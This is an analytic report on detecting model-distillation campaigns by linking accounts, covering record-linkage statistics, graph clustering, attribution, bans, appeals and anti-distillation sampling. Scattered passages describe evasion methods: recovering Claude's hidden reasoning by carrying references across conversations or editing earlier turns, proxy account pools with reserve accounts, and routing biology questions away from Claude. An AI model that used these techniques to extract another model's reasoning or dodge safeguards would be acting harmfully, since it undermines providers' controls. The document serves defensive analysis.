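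That last result is low because a u of 0.00001 means that about 50,000 unrelated pairs share a card. A single agency that pays for 300 clients would create 44,850 of those pairs.

A provider can estimate u by comparing random pairs of accounts, since nearly all of them are unrelated. Estimating m is harder, because it requires campaigns that the provider has already identified. If the provider found most of those through shared cards, its estimate of m for cards will be much too high. With an estimate of 0.95, a card mismatch would have a weight of −1.3, and the odds that the pair with the same network and template is linked would change from 3 to 1 in favour, to 5 to 1 against. The provider would be worse at finding campaigns that use a separate card for each account.

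Fellegi and Sunter set two cut-offs. Pairs above the higher one count as links, pairs below the lower one don't, and people review the pairs in between. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016), this rule sends the fewest possible pairs to reviewers for any chosen rates of false and missed links. But *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) calls the choice of cut-offs subjective, because in practice it depends on manual review or on measuring accuracy at different settings. Even if only one pair in 100,000 fell between the cut-offs, the platform in the example would have 50,000 pairs to review. At five minutes each, that is about two years of full-time work for one person.

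In ordinary record linkage, if each person appears only once in each file, a record can have only one true match. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* therefore links the highest-scoring pair first and discards every other pair that contains either record. A provider can't use this safeguard, because one operator may have thousands of accounts.

### When one supplier provides several signals

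Adding the weights assumes that the signals are independent, meaning that a match on one doesn't make a match on another more likely. The market for accounts often makes this assumption false.

Suppose a proxy service sells 1,000 packages, each containing an account, a virtual card, a network route and client software. The campaign in the example gets 500 of its accounts this way, and 500 separate customers buy one package each. Nobody else uses that card brand, route or software. Any two package accounts match on all three signals. Each signal has an m of about 0.25, a u of about 0.000075 and a weight of 3.5.

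Adding all three weights to the starting odds gives 6.6, or nearly 4 million to 1 in favour of a shared operator. The true chance is one in four, because the package accounts form about 500,000 pairs and only about 125,000 of these join two campaign accounts. Counting the package as a single signal gives the correct odds of 1 to 3 (3.5 − 4 = −0.5).

*(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) credits Smith and Newcombe with first pointing out, in 1975, that signals may not be independent. It also describes a comparison where modelling the dependence improved accuracy when the fields were poor at telling people apart, but made little difference when they were good at it. Modelling the dependence would therefore probably help a provider that has only card brands and networks to compare.

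The provider can avoid the problem by measuring how often pairs of unrelated accounts match on the whole combination. In the example, a sample of a million random pairs would contain about 75 such matches. This doesn't work for very rare combinations, because one that matches in one in a billion pairs would turn up only about five times on the whole platform. A cautious provider could instead count only the strongest signal from each likely supplier, and could still add evidence from the buyer, such as the subject of the questions.

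### Five billion pairs

If the provider compares 5 billion pairs of accounts and wrongly links even one unrelated pair in a million, it creates about 5,000 false links.

The share of links that are false depends on the campaign's size. If the provider finds 60% of the 500,000 pairs in the 1,000-account campaign, more than 98% of the links it makes are correct. The campaign has so many true links because its accounts all connect to each other, while the false links are scattered over about 9,500 accounts. A campaign of 50 accounts has only 1,225 pairs, so even if the provider found all of them, four out of five links on the platform would be false.

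The number of false links grows with the square of the number of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so the same error rate would produce 500,000 false links.

SynchroTrap, Cao and colleagues' system at Facebook, compares only accounts that used the same network address or acted on the same target. This greatly reduces computation and avoids many coincidental links, but the system never compares two accounts from one operator if they have no address or target in common.

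### How chains join strangers

The simplest way for a provider to turn linked pairs of accounts into groups is to put two accounts in the same group whenever a path of links joins them. Each group is then a connected component. SynchroTrap does this after discarding every pair whose similarity is below a threshold.

The drawback is that one link is enough to merge two groups. If account A shares a card with B, B shares an address with C, and C shares a template with D, A and D end up in the same cluster even though they have nothing in common.

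A standard result about random graphs is that chains of false links soon end, and groups stay small, if accounts have fewer than one false link each on average. Above one, a single giant group forms. If a rule falsely links one in a million pairs of accounts, the average is 0.1 false links per account on a platform of 100,000 accounts, one on a platform of a million, and two on a platform of two million. At an average of two, about 80% of all accounts would belong to the same group. A rule that worked well in a small test could therefore fail on a large platform.

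False links are also less random than this, because they collect around things that many people share. Cao and colleagues found that most network addresses had fewer than 100 Facebook users a day, but a few had more than 100,000. Linking every pair of users at one of those addresses would create more than 5 billion links.

A very busy account can have the same effect. Khilar searched the Chutes traffic for hand-offs, where one account's request closely follows another's answer. The busiest accounts finish requests every few milliseconds, so they appeared to hand work to many unrelated accounts, which were then merged. The search recovered at most 25% of most simulated pools and mixed real accounts with simulated ones. Khilar suggests removing the busiest accounts first or adjusting for each account's request rate.

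It can be hard to tell whether a shared object belongs to an operator or a supplier. In *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams sent by text message, one web domain appeared in messages from 13 scammers. The scammers could be one gang or separate customers of the same service. The study also found that scammers changed some payment addresses every 30 minutes, so the lack of a shared address was only weak evidence that two scammers were unconnected.

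One remedy is to require more than one shared object. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009), in *BotGraph*, looked for Hotmail accounts that spammers operated through hijacked computers. They linked two accounts only if they had shared IP addresses in at least two separately run networks. Unrelated customers of one internet company may share an address when the company reassigns it, but they are much less likely to share addresses across several companies' networks by chance. Residential proxies now weaken this test, because unrelated customers of one proxy service can route traffic through the same home connections in many networks.

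### Dense groups and communities

Accounts in the same campaign should have many links to each other, while an unrelated account grouped with them by accident may have only one. Dense-group methods use this difference. Fraudar, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2016, scores a group by dividing the total weight of its internal links by its number of members. It gives less weight to links through very popular objects. It starts with everyone in one group, repeatedly removes the member who contributes least, and keeps the best-scoring group it finds.

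If 100 campaign accounts have 3,000 equally weighted links among them, their score is 3,000/100, or 30. Adding an unrelated account with one link to the group lowers the score to 3,001/101, or about 29.7, so Fraudar leaves that account out. The operator can't lower the score by adding links to honest accounts, because only links inside the group count.

But this score doesn't reliably separate two campaigns. If a single link connects two groups like this, their combined score is 6,001/200, or 30.005, slightly better than either group's score alone, so Fraudar would merge them.

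Community detection handles this case better. It looks for a way to divide the accounts that leaves far fewer links between groups than chance would produce. In the example, if the links were placed at random but each account kept the same number, about 3,000 would run between the two groups. Only one does, so a community method would separate them.

The Fraudar researchers tested their program on a graph of who followed whom on Twitter in 2009. *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage* (2017) reports that it found a block of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts with 68% of the possible links, or nearly 12 million. *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters* (Schaffhauser, 2016) reports that the researchers labelled 57% of the followers in the block and 40% of the accounts they followed as fraudulent, compared with 12% and 25% in control groups. The block contained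 more fraud than usual, but many of its accounts showed no visible sign of fraud.

Fraudar was much less useful for detecting extraction. When Khilar used it to monitor accounts' questions, it caught simulated campaigns in at most 1% of weeks and raised false alarms in 2.9%. A dense-group method can find only groups that are densely linked in its data, and the questions apparently didn't provide enough links.

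*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011) found a similar problem on Renren, a Chinese social network, where 80% of 660,000 fake accounts had no links to other fake accounts. The rest formed loose groups, mostly by accident. Earlier detection methods had assumed that fake accounts would befriend each other and form tight groups. The links in this study were friendships, which operators can easily avoid creating. Shared payment records or software are harder to avoid, but an operator who buys every account from a different supplier could leave equally few links.

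### Growing a group from known accounts

A provider with a seed can avoid grouping the whole platform by adding only accounts that have links to several seed members.

Suppose the seed has 20 accounts, another campaign account has a 30% chance of a link to each of them, and an innocent account has a 0.1% chance. If the provider required only one link, it would add nearly 2,000 of the platform's 99,000 innocent accounts. If it required three, it would still find about 96% of the remaining campaign accounts and would add, on average, only 0.1 innocent accounts.

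This calculation again assumes that the links are independent. If ten of the 20 seed accounts came from one proxy service, another customer of that service could match all ten at once. The provider should therefore require links to seed accounts from different suppliers, or links based on different kinds of evidence.

If each new account is added to the seed, one wrongly included account can bring in its neighbours, and the group can spread along chains as a connected component does. Keeping the original seed fixed limits this spread but may miss accounts that resemble only the newer members.

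### Results from deployed systems

BotGraph identified over 26 million spam accounts in logs covering about 500 million Hotmail users. The table breaks down SynchroTrap's August 2013 results by the five kinds of activity it searched separately at Facebook and Instagram.

| Activity | Groups | Accounts | Precision | Already caught by other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% | 24% |
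| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% | 11% |
| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 100% | No comparison |
| Log-ins | 321 | 564,000 | 100% | 2% |

These results show that grouping can find accounts that other methods miss. But Facebook's reviewers checked whether each account was malicious, not whether it belonged with the others in its group. If SynchroTrap had merged two spammers' accounts into one group, precision would still have been 100%. Yuan and colleagues reported manual checks at WeChat that also don't show whether accounts were grouped correctly.

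The difference may not have mattered much to Facebook, since it wanted to stop spam no matter who sent it. But a model provider that wants to know how much one company extracted must group the accounts correctly.

Within a group, Facebook cancelled an account's action only if every other account had at least one matching action. This protected the normal activity of people whose accounts a spammer had hijacked.

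### Splitting a group with several buyers

Grouping accounts mainly by cards, addresses and client software may show which ones came from one proxy service, but not who bought access to them. To separate the buyers, the provider has to set those signals aside and regroup the traffic by things the buyers choose, such as prompt templates, subjects and job schedules.

*Tracking What Works* (2026) uses a similar two-step method for infostealers, programs that steal passwords and other data. It first groups infections by the software product that attackers used as bait, then divides each product group by version number. The researchers treat only these version groups as campaigns, and judge their relevance only after the division. For a model provider, the proxy service would correspond to the product, and a buyer's template to the version.

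The same study tracks, from one period to the next, campaigns that use games as bait. It treats two groups as the same campaign if their identifiers have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6. Two groups with eight identifiers each would need to share six of the ten distinct identifiers between them. A provider could compare templates and client settings in the same way to recognise a buyer after the proxy service has replaced all its accounts.

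The links can also show where to divide a group. *Graph based bot-user detection*, a patent for the BotGraph method, describes using a graph's structure to separate botnets from each other and bots from normal users. One simple way is to gradually raise the threshold for counting two accounts as linked. As the weaker links disappear, a group containing two buyers' accounts may split into one group for each buyer.

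Assigning each account to a single group isn't enough if the pool sends several buyers' requests through each account. The provider then has to group requests or whole conversations, and allow an account to appear in more than one group. Suppose a pool sends 10,000 requests a day, of which 3,000 contain one unusual template and 1,000 contain another. The provider can attribute those requests to two probable buyers. The other 6,000 may come from hundreds of ordinary customers or from a third developer that varies its prompts, so the provider should leave them unassigned until it has better evidence.

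Templates can also mislead, because one developer may use different templates for programming and mathematics, and two unrelated developers may copy the same public one. If requests using two different templates switch to a newly released model within the same hour and pause during the same maintenance period, a single buyer is more likely. The proxy service's own outages aren't evidence of this, because they interrupt every buyer at once.

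### Testing the groups without knowing the answer

A provider rarely learns who controlled each account, so it has to test its groups indirectly. It can leave one signal out when it builds the groups, then check whether accounts in the same group match on that signal more often than expected.

Suppose a provider groups 200 accounts without using payment data. The group contains 19,900 pairs, so if random pairs share a card issuer 1% of the time, about 199 should match by chance. Finding 10,000 matches would be strong evidence that the grouping isn't random. But the provider would get almost the same result if it had merged two operators with 100 accounts each, each using a different card issuer, since that would produce 9,900 matches. It should therefore check which accounts match as well as how many pairs do. The test also fails if the same supplier provides both the card issuer signal and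 the signals used to build the group.

Cao and colleagues checked SynchroTrap's results against Facebook friendships, which it doesn't use. They compared the results with SybilRank, a system that ranks accounts by their connections to real users. Of the accounts caught installing malicious apps, 80% were in the lowest quarter of the ranking, compared with the 25% expected from a random selection. Some accounts caught uploading spam photos ranked high, but SynchroTrap wasn't necessarily wrong about them. Spammers probably preferred hijacked accounts with many real friends, which a test based on friendships would miss.

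Human reviewers can examine details that the program doesn't use. If they check 300 random accounts and find no mistakes, the provider can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%. For SynchroTrap's 564,000 log-in accounts, a 1% error rate would mean more than 5,600 errors. The provider should also sample whole groups, because a random sample of accounts comes mostly from the largest groups. Reviewers should also see pairs of accounts and judge whether they share an operator, because checking accounts one at a time can't reveal that the program grouped different operators' accounts together.

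Reviewers may see a connection because the program has told them there is one. Mixing in unlabeled control pairs, much as the Fraudar study used control groups, shows how often this happens. Review is much worse at finding accounts that the groups missed. If the groups left out 400 of a campaign's 1,000 accounts, a random sample of 300 accounts from the rest of the platform would contain only about one of the 400.

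The provider can also save a copy of its groups and compare them with cases it confirms later, for example through disputed payments, failed identity checks or a separate investigation. If five accounts turn out to belong to one operator, they should all be in the same saved group. This tests the grouping more directly than checking whether the accounts were malicious.

But a good system can score badly on later cases if their labels are late or wrong. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated a model provider facing several kinds of abuse, including coordinated distillation campaigns. The simulation recorded both the true labels and the delayed, partly wrong ones that a real safety team would have. The detector's average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect, was 0.993 against the true labels but only 0.313 against the team's. The data were synthetic and the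 detector judged individual sessions, so the gap for groups of accounts could be quite different.

Confirmed cases are also a biased sample, because they come from the campaigns that were easiest to expose. If investigators find most cases through shared payment cards, a grouping method that relies on cards will match those cases well, even if it misses every operator who uses a separate card for each account.

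## Naming the operator, banning the accounts and correcting wrong links

A provider may know that 300 accounts share a dispatcher and a prompt template without knowing whether they serve an AI developer, a reseller or a university. To name a company, it needs evidence connecting the accounts to particular people or plans.

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It does not say what probability "high confidence" stands for.

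### Metadata that matches employees

Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. This metadata is probably the most direct evidence in either case, because it leads to people whose employer is known, while a payment card or network address may lead only to a proxy service.

The strength of this evidence depends on which details matched. A work e-mail address would be strong evidence, but a username made from an initial and a surname could easily match by chance. Suppose a company has 100 senior people with public profiles, and each one's likely username fits one account in 10,000 by chance. About 1% of all accounts would then fit one of them, so a group of 300 unrelated accounts would produce about three matches. Anthropic has not published which details it used or how many accounts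 matched.

Even a correct match doesn't prove that the person was working for the company at the time. Researchers in China also buy resold access for their own projects, and several buyers may share one pool. Clients can send false metadata too, so an operator could in principle frame a competitor.

Employees' requests to the model can also identify their company. In September, Anthropic reported that Zhipu's staff gave up on its Fable model and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another company's model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Anthropic doesn't say how it knew their reasons, but someone most likely wrote them in a request.

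When a service relays its users' requests, the content of those requests is risky evidence of who runs the account. An employee of a Chinese technology company gave DeepSeek internal documents about the company's main AI programme, and DeepSeek forwarded them to Claude. An investigator who judged the account by those documents would have wrongly accused the employee's company of running it.

### Release dates and reports from other companies

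Anthropic identified MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then checked the campaign's timing against the company's public product plans. Timing can help test an existing suspicion, but it is a poor way to choose a suspect. Suppose seven AI developers each release a model every three months, and a campaign "fits" if it ends in the month before a release. A randomly timed campaign would fit any one developer's schedule a third of the time, and at least one of the seven schedules 94% of the time. If the provider already suspects one company, a fit at most triples the odds that the company is responsible.

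MiniMax's move to a new Claude model within 24 hours is also weak evidence of who was responsible, because many honest customers upgrade on the first day too.

Anthropic found the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could have recorded which skills the campaign targeted and then checked whether the new model improved at them. Anthropic has not said whether it did this.

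Reports from other companies are valuable if those companies reached the same conclusion independently. Two providers that both see traffic from one proxy service have confirmed only that the service is a problem for both of them. The evidence would be much more convincing if the second provider had matched its own accounts to MiniMax's staff before hearing that Anthropic suspected MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't say which companies helped or which campaigns they helped with.

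Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic published web domains and a server address for the fake dating apps, but nothing similar for the distillation campaigns. Outsiders can't tell how many other explanations Anthropic considered, or how it established that Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen models. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check the attributions without making customers' data public.

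### Ban now or keep watching

The simplest response is to ban each account as soon as the evidence against it is strong enough. This limits what the account can collect, but it also shows the operator which behaviour gets accounts banned. Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation and act against all of its accounts, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time.

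Waiting to ban accounts can reveal more of them, but the operator keeps collecting answers in the meantime. In a hypothetical example, an operator has 5,000 accounts, of which the provider can identify 1,500 on the first day and 4,500 after a week. If the provider bans the 1,500 immediately, the other accounts need to send only 43% more requests each to make up for them. If it waits a week and bans 4,500, the remaining 500 would each have to send ten times as many. But at 3 million exchanges a day, the operator would collect 21 million during that week, more than Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February.

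The provider can reduce this harm by withholding the most valuable output from suspected accounts while it investigates. It could also ask for proof of identity, which gives honest customers a chance to respond but warns the operator.

Even a well-timed ban does little if the operator has a reserve pool, as Alibaba did. Reserve accounts may have sent few or no requests before the ban, so watching the active pool for longer won't necessarily expose them. The provider may be able to identify them after the ban, when previously quiet accounts suddenly take over the banned accounts' work.

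An operator's activity after a ban can also improve the evidence. Within weeks of Anthropic's ban on the platform that gave life scientists access to Claude, the operator was developing the platform on consumer subscriptions registered under new identities. Anthropic learned from this activity that the developers were sending biology questions to more permissive models and had written a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

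### Recognising a replacement

The best measurements of how people return after a ban come from Wikipedia. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) studied 8,551 pairs of accounts, each a banned account and a later one by the same person. The pairs came from groups of accounts that Wikipedia's moderators had already linked.

Half of the replacements appeared within about four days and 20 hours of the ban, though some took years. Replacements typically lasted three and a half days before moderators banned them too, compared with 18 days for the original accounts. But 31.8% outlasted the accounts they replaced.

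People who returned after a ban tended to go back to the same subjects. The pages edited by the old account and its replacement had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.12, against 0.0001 for unrelated banned accounts. The replacements that lasted longest had more distinctive new usernames and swore less, but their edits overlapped slightly more with the old accounts' pages than other replacements' edits did. The researchers' classifier could distinguish replacements from harmless new accounts after only three edits, with an AUC of 0.85. Using only account dates and durations, it did no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50), so almost all the useful evidence came from what people edited and wrote.

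An AI provider could similarly compare new accounts' prompts and subjects with those of banned ones, though this would work less well for relays because their customers choose the subjects.

The researchers also tried to match each replacement with the right banned account. Their method ranked the right one first in roughly 94–97% of cases, but from only about 50 candidates. With 50,000 candidates that were equally easy to confuse, an average of at least 30 wrong accounts would rank above the right one. A provider that has banned tens of thousands of accounts should therefore compare groups of accounts, or narrow the candidates first.

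The study also includes only people whom moderators caught twice, so it can't show how the most successful evaders behave. It counts only accounts created after the ban as replacements, which would exclude the accounts Alibaba already had in reserve. A provider needs to look for old accounts that change their behaviour after a ban as well as for new ones.

Niverthi and colleagues warn moderators not to punish anyone purely on suspicion of ban evasion, and recommend using their tools to supplement human judgement.

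### What Anthropic's October figures measure

Anthropic often banned accounts less than two hours after a campaign began. In October 2026 it also reported a 90–99% fall in harvested data, measured in extracted reasoning tokens, but Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes that fall to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning rather than to the bans.

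Most of those safeguards work without linking any accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered Claude's hidden reasoning by carrying references to it from one conversation into another. 许 reports that older Claude models can no longer read newer models' reasoning, and that only the organisation that made a request can reuse the reasoning Claude Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. On two other models, API accounts created after 31 August can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which had been a common way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. A classifier also blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning.

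The restriction to one organisation could be especially awkward for a large pool of accounts. If a dispatcher moves a conversation to an account in another organisation, the reasoning can't move with it.

Anthropic gives no separate figure for what linking and bans achieved. If bans halved the number of extraction attempts and the other safeguards stopped 95% of the rest, the total fall would be 97.5%, compared with 95% from the safeguards alone. Both figures are within the range Anthropic reported. Its estimate of extraction would also fall if operators moved to accounts it hasn't recognised.

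Some evidence suggests that the defences reduced more than reasoning tokens. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. It doesn't say how much of that traffic it stopped by banning accounts and how much by blocking requests.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes that the reduction is the company's own estimate. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get round all the new protections, and doesn't know how long the results will last. Operators may also switch to other targets, as Zhipu did when Fable proved too difficult.

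Anthropic's false-positive rate of less than 0.1% is for the classifier that blocks requests. It doesn't measure how often Anthropic links the wrong accounts or bans the wrong customer. Even a low rate of wrongful blocks can affect many people. If the rate were 0.1% per request and the errors were independent, a coding agent that made 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so honest customers can be charged for requests that were wrongly blocked.

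The errors probably fall mostly on a few customers whose work resembles extraction. Anthropic estimated that a different safeguard, hidden restrictions in Fable 5 intended to hinder the development of competing models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations were of average size, the restrictions would affect about 30% of their requests.

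### Correcting a wrong link

The harm from a wrong link depends on whose account it is, so a provider shouldn't respond to every suspicious group with the same ban.

If the provider bans the whole group, a company with many keys may lose every product that depends on the model. Unless there is strong evidence of extraction, the provider can contact the company first, or limit the suspicious keys and leave the others working. Evaluators also need a way to explain themselves, since their questions can look just like those in an extraction campaign. The provider could register their projects in advance, but it would have to check them, because fraudulent operators have already exploited research programmes.

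A customer whose key was stolen should normally keep the account. The provider should also remove the customer's older activity from the group of linked accounts, or the customer's colleagues and suppliers may come under suspicion.

People who use resold access are harder to protect. A ban on the reseller's accounts cuts them off even if their own requests were harmless, and they may lose money they paid in advance. The customers whose requests Moonshot forwarded had no account with Anthropic, so they had no ban of their own to appeal. The provider can still avoid treating them as members of the campaign when it counts exchanges or shares evidence.

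One successful appeal can reveal a mistake that affects many other accounts. Suppose a provider bans 300 accounts because they share a payment card, and one owner proves that the card belongs to an agency. The provider should then review the other 299 bans, even if their owners did not appeal. To do this, it has to record which links led to each ban. It should also recheck any accounts it later added to the group because they resembled one of the 300.

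Customers can contest a decision only if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid the Fable 5 restrictions so that it could release the model quickly, and argued that people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses. According to Willison, it soon called this "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to show users when it flagged a request and to give API customers a reason.

Telling a banned customer that their card matched 40 other accounts would help an honest customer explain the match, but it would also teach an operator to use separate cards. The provider could instead say only that the problem concerns payment, and let a reviewer who can see the details ask for an explanation.

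### What appeals reveal about mistakes

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives ban and appeal counts for the second half of 2025. The table compares them with the figures for the first half of 2026.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
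| Reversals per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| Reversals per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

People appealed about equally often in both periods, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned a different mix of accounts. We can't tell which from the counts, which cover every kind of ban. Some appeals may also concern bans from the previous period.

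The reversals are also a poor guide to how many bans were wrong. If the only wrongful bans in the first half of 2026 were the ones Anthropic reversed, its error rate was about 0.4%. If people who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did, it was about 10.6%. Neither assumption is very plausible, because honest customers probably appeal more often than fraudsters, but many open another account or go to a competitor instead. Reviewers can also make mistakes, including letting a persuasive operator back in.

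A provider could get a much better estimate of its mistaken-ban rate by reviewing a random sample of distillation bans, whether or not the customers appealed. If independent reviewers found 20 mistakes among 1,000 bans, the true rate would probably be between 1% and 3%. The reviewers would need enough evidence to recognise a mistake, which may be hard to get if the customer never responds.

### Sharing evidence with other companies

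An operator banned by one provider can continue at another, so Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Suitable indicators include a server's address, a rare software fingerprint and the hash of a fixed prompt. Another provider can search its own logs for them and may find part of the same campaign.

When providers share indicators, one company's mistake can spread to all the others. Suppose that four providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of honest customers, independently. The chance that somebody who uses all four loses every account is one in a trillion. If each provider automatically copied the others' bans, that chance would be about 0.4%. Shared indicators are therefore safer as a reason to investigate than as a ban list. They also need dates, because addresses get reassigned.

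Sharing prompts with other companies raises a more serious privacy problem. Relayed conversations contained personal details and company secrets of people who never chose to deal with Anthropic. Its investigators examined some of these conversations closely enough to describe a user's surveillance data and the cameras it came from. Sharing them would expose those people again. Hashing a prompt hides its text, but a company that already has the same text can recognise it. A provider can limit the harm by sharing only the fixed template the operator added, after checking that it contains nothing from a customer.

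Sharing evidence also raises a competition problem, because the companies involved compete with each other and with the developers they accuse. If they agreed to refuse a customer, they could shut a competitor out of the market, perhaps on weak evidence. Antitrust is already a sensitive subject for other reasons. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. AI companies have also sought a broad exemption from antitrust liability for a coordinated slowdown, a bid the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360.

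Neither dispute is about distillation indicators, and sharing a fraudulent server's address is very different from agreeing to slow development. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests. The antitrust objection would be weaker if each provider investigated independently and made its own decision about the customer.

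### A defence that needs no links

A provider can also make its answers less useful for training, even if it doesn't know which accounts belong together. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to change how the model chooses its words so that another model learns less from them. The provider can adjust the strength, but a stronger setting makes the original model less accurate for honest customers too.

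*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this drawback. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers that software generates from a starting value called a seed. The same question with the same seed should produce the same answer. Normally, each request gets a new seed.

In the proposed method, the provider sorts questions into buckets by meaning and counts how many questions each account has asked in each bucket. It calculates the seed from the bucket and the count, using a secret key. One account's third question about compound interest therefore gets the same seed as every other account's third question in that bucket. No account gets the same seed twice, so a customer with one account receives answers as good and as varied as before. But an operator who spreads similar questions over many accounts gets answers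 that resemble each other, and a model trained on them learns less.

In the simplest case, K accounts each send the same request T times. Normally, the operator gets KT independent answers, and the upper limit on the gap between the new model's performance on its training data and on fresh examples shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared seeds, every account gets the same T answers, so the limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. If 100 accounts each make 1,000 requests, the operator gets 100,000 answers but only 1,000 different ones, and the limit is ten times higher than it would be with independent answers.

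When the questions fall into N buckets, the corresponding rate is 1/√(NT), with extra terms that depend partly on how much the questions within a bucket differ. The theory therefore predicts a large benefit only if the operator has many more accounts than buckets. A campaign with 3,500 accounts that covers 10,000 narrow subjects wouldn't meet that condition.

The researchers tested the method by training small models on a large model's answers to mathematics and programming problems. They posed each problem in ten wordings, and questions in the same bucket had a 70% chance of sharing a seed. The table shows how many percentage points each small model gained.

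| Test | Small model | Gain with normal seeds | Gain with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-3.1-8B | 29.8 | 19.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.6 | 8.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 26.5 | 21.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 8.5 |

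The small models still kept 56–81% of their usual gains, so the method weakens distillation without preventing it. Asking each problem in ten wordings also gave the shared seeds many chances to take effect, so an operator who asked each problem only once would probably lose less of those gains.

Diao and colleagues acknowledge that an operator might adapt, for example by keeping similar questions on one account, though that would leave more evidence for a per-account monitor to detect. The method also depends on sorting questions well. In a test with image models, fully sharing the seeds more than tripled a standard measure of the copied model's error, from 8.5 to 29.8. When the seeds were only partly shared and 30% of requests went to a random bucket, the error rose only to 9.2.

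Honest users can also notice the shared seeds when they compare answers. Evaluators who use many accounts would see less variety than the model really produces, so the researchers recommend giving them an approved route without shared seeds. If 30 students opened new accounts and asked the same homework question, they might all get the same essay.
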